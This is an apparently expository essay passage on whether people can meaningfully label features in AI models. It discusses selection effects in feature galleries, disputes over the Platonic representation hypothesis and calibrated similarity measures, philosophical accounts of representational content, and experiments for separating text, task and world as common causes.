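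A gallery of researchers' best-labelled features draws only on the top row, so it looks equally impressive in both columns. The labels may all be correct, but the gallery can't show whether models tend to learn what people have names for, because the evidence for that is in the rows it leaves out. To find out, researchers would have to take a random sample of features and report what share they could label. In this example, that share would be 74% if there were a common cause and 50% if there weren't.

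Selection can also make wrong labels look right. Suppose we give 10,000 features meaningless labels and test each label by using it to guess whether each of ten passages activates the feature. If every guess is a coin toss, the chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so about ten labels will get a perfect score by luck. Showing only those ten would make the labels look accurate, but nearly all of them would lose their perfect score if retested on new passages.

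Researchers comparing two models often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that this can be misleading. They filled the layers of two artificial models with independent random numbers, so the models had nothing in common. The best match still scored higher when each model had 128 layers than when each had 2, because there were 16,384 pairs of layers to choose from instead of 4.

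### Do models converge on the same representations?

Their target was a well-known claim about what different models have in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways. For instance, when a vision model's activations for two pictures are close together, a language model's activations for the two captions are too. Huh and colleagues suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's theory of ideal forms. If they are right, regularities in the world are a good candidate for the common factor, since people presumably form concepts from the same reality.

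Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 picture-caption pairs, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They used two main kinds of measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities between inputs in one model with those in the other at once. Neighbour overlap counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

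Unrelated models score above zero on both measures, but by different amounts. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of model size. The chance level of CKA rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so it tends to be higher for larger models.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They picked the best pair of layers afresh after each shuffle, so that the correction also covered selection. If *s* is the real score and τ is a threshold that about 5% of the scores exceed by chance, then for a measure with a maximum of 1,

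calibrated score = (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

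The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) say in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of CKA can depend mostly on the layers with the highest effective dimensionality, which needn't be the ones that match best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. Calibration lowers the scores to 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model now looks less similar. In one family of language models, calibrating the best match turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement "remains open".

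They also looked at why neighbour overlap had collapsed in another 2026 study with much larger sets of inputs. The ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the same measure is a much stricter test. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap didn't collapse. Different models may therefore all place horses near other horses but differ in which horses are nearest to each other.

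However these disputes turn out, similarity between models can't settle what their states are about. This is the main objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Two models could organise pictures in exactly the same way, whether the matching state in both stands for *horse* or for *horse or cow at night*. The similarity score would be the same in either case, because it compares the models with each other, not with the world. The paper accepts that models might converge on useful structures, but argues that showing these structures represent reality requires an account of what they do for each model.

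The paper also treats the recalibration as a sign that the disjunction problem matters in practice. But calibration only removes chance agreement, and two models could agree for reasons other than chance while the content of their states remained unsettled.

### Text, tasks and the world

Similarity between models may still help explain why people can recognise features. If very different models learn the same patterns, whatever causes this might also have led people to name those patterns.

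For language models, the obvious candidate is human text, because they learn from the same words that labellers use. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently trained models of how atoms interact share the same periodic organisation of chemistry, whatever their architecture or training data. Human text can't explain this agreement. But the models all had the same kind of task, which could explain it just as well as chemistry could.

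Tasks and data may each explain part of what models share. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two learners with different training objectives come to rank distances in the same order but disagree on their sizes. In that setting, the data explains the shared ranking, and the objectives explain why the sizes differ.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis supports the view that the world is the factor that explains both. It holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at much the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organised. If so, a model and a person could both have a concept of horses without either learning it from the other.

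For David Lewis, the world also helps to fix content, because more *natural* properties are better candidates for what we refer to (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*). Some properties seem less arbitrary than others. Being green, for example, is more natural than being "grue", which means green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. Those who use the notion of naturalness hold that such differences would exist even if there were no people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Properties*).

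On this view, naturalness could be a common factor in both content and recognition. It would help make a state mean *horse* rather than *horse or cow at night*, and it would also explain why developers think of *horse* first. The natural abstraction hypothesis alone doesn't imply this, since it predicts which concepts learners will acquire, not what gives a state its content. Many philosophers also reject naturalness, and some think it projects human concerns onto the world.

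### Contents that people have no words for

The agreement may also fail. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease nobody has named, or something that fits none of our categories.

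If we introduced a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes, we would know no more about the factor than we do from the flashing light. Cappelen and Dever would prefer the word to mean the property itself, though they doubt our usual ways of borrowing words from experts would work with an AI system. Sometimes the closest human concept might be good enough for communication.

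They argue only that alien contents are possible. If such contents are common, many features will represent patterns that models learn but people don't name. A developer who gives one of these features the nearest familiar label may score well on ordinary examples but be wrong about unusual ones.

### When a further common factor is needed

We need to look for a further common factor only if labels fit a random sample of features more often than they would by chance. The content and the evidence must also be distinct facts, with neither causing the other. For example, if developers trained a state to match their label, the training already explains why the label fits.

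Where these conditions hold, experiments could help to tell the candidates apart.

| Candidate | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared human text | Train similar models with and without text that people wrote | People can name far fewer features in the models without it |
| Shared tasks | Keep the data the same and change the task | The features that people can name change with the task |
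| Regularities in the world | Weaken one regularity in a simulated world, keeping the task the same and using no text | Models stop learning the matching feature, whatever their architecture |

More than one of these results could occur, because text, tasks and the world may all contribute. People write about horses partly because horses are conspicuous in the world, so a model trained on text could have a horse feature because of both the text and the world.
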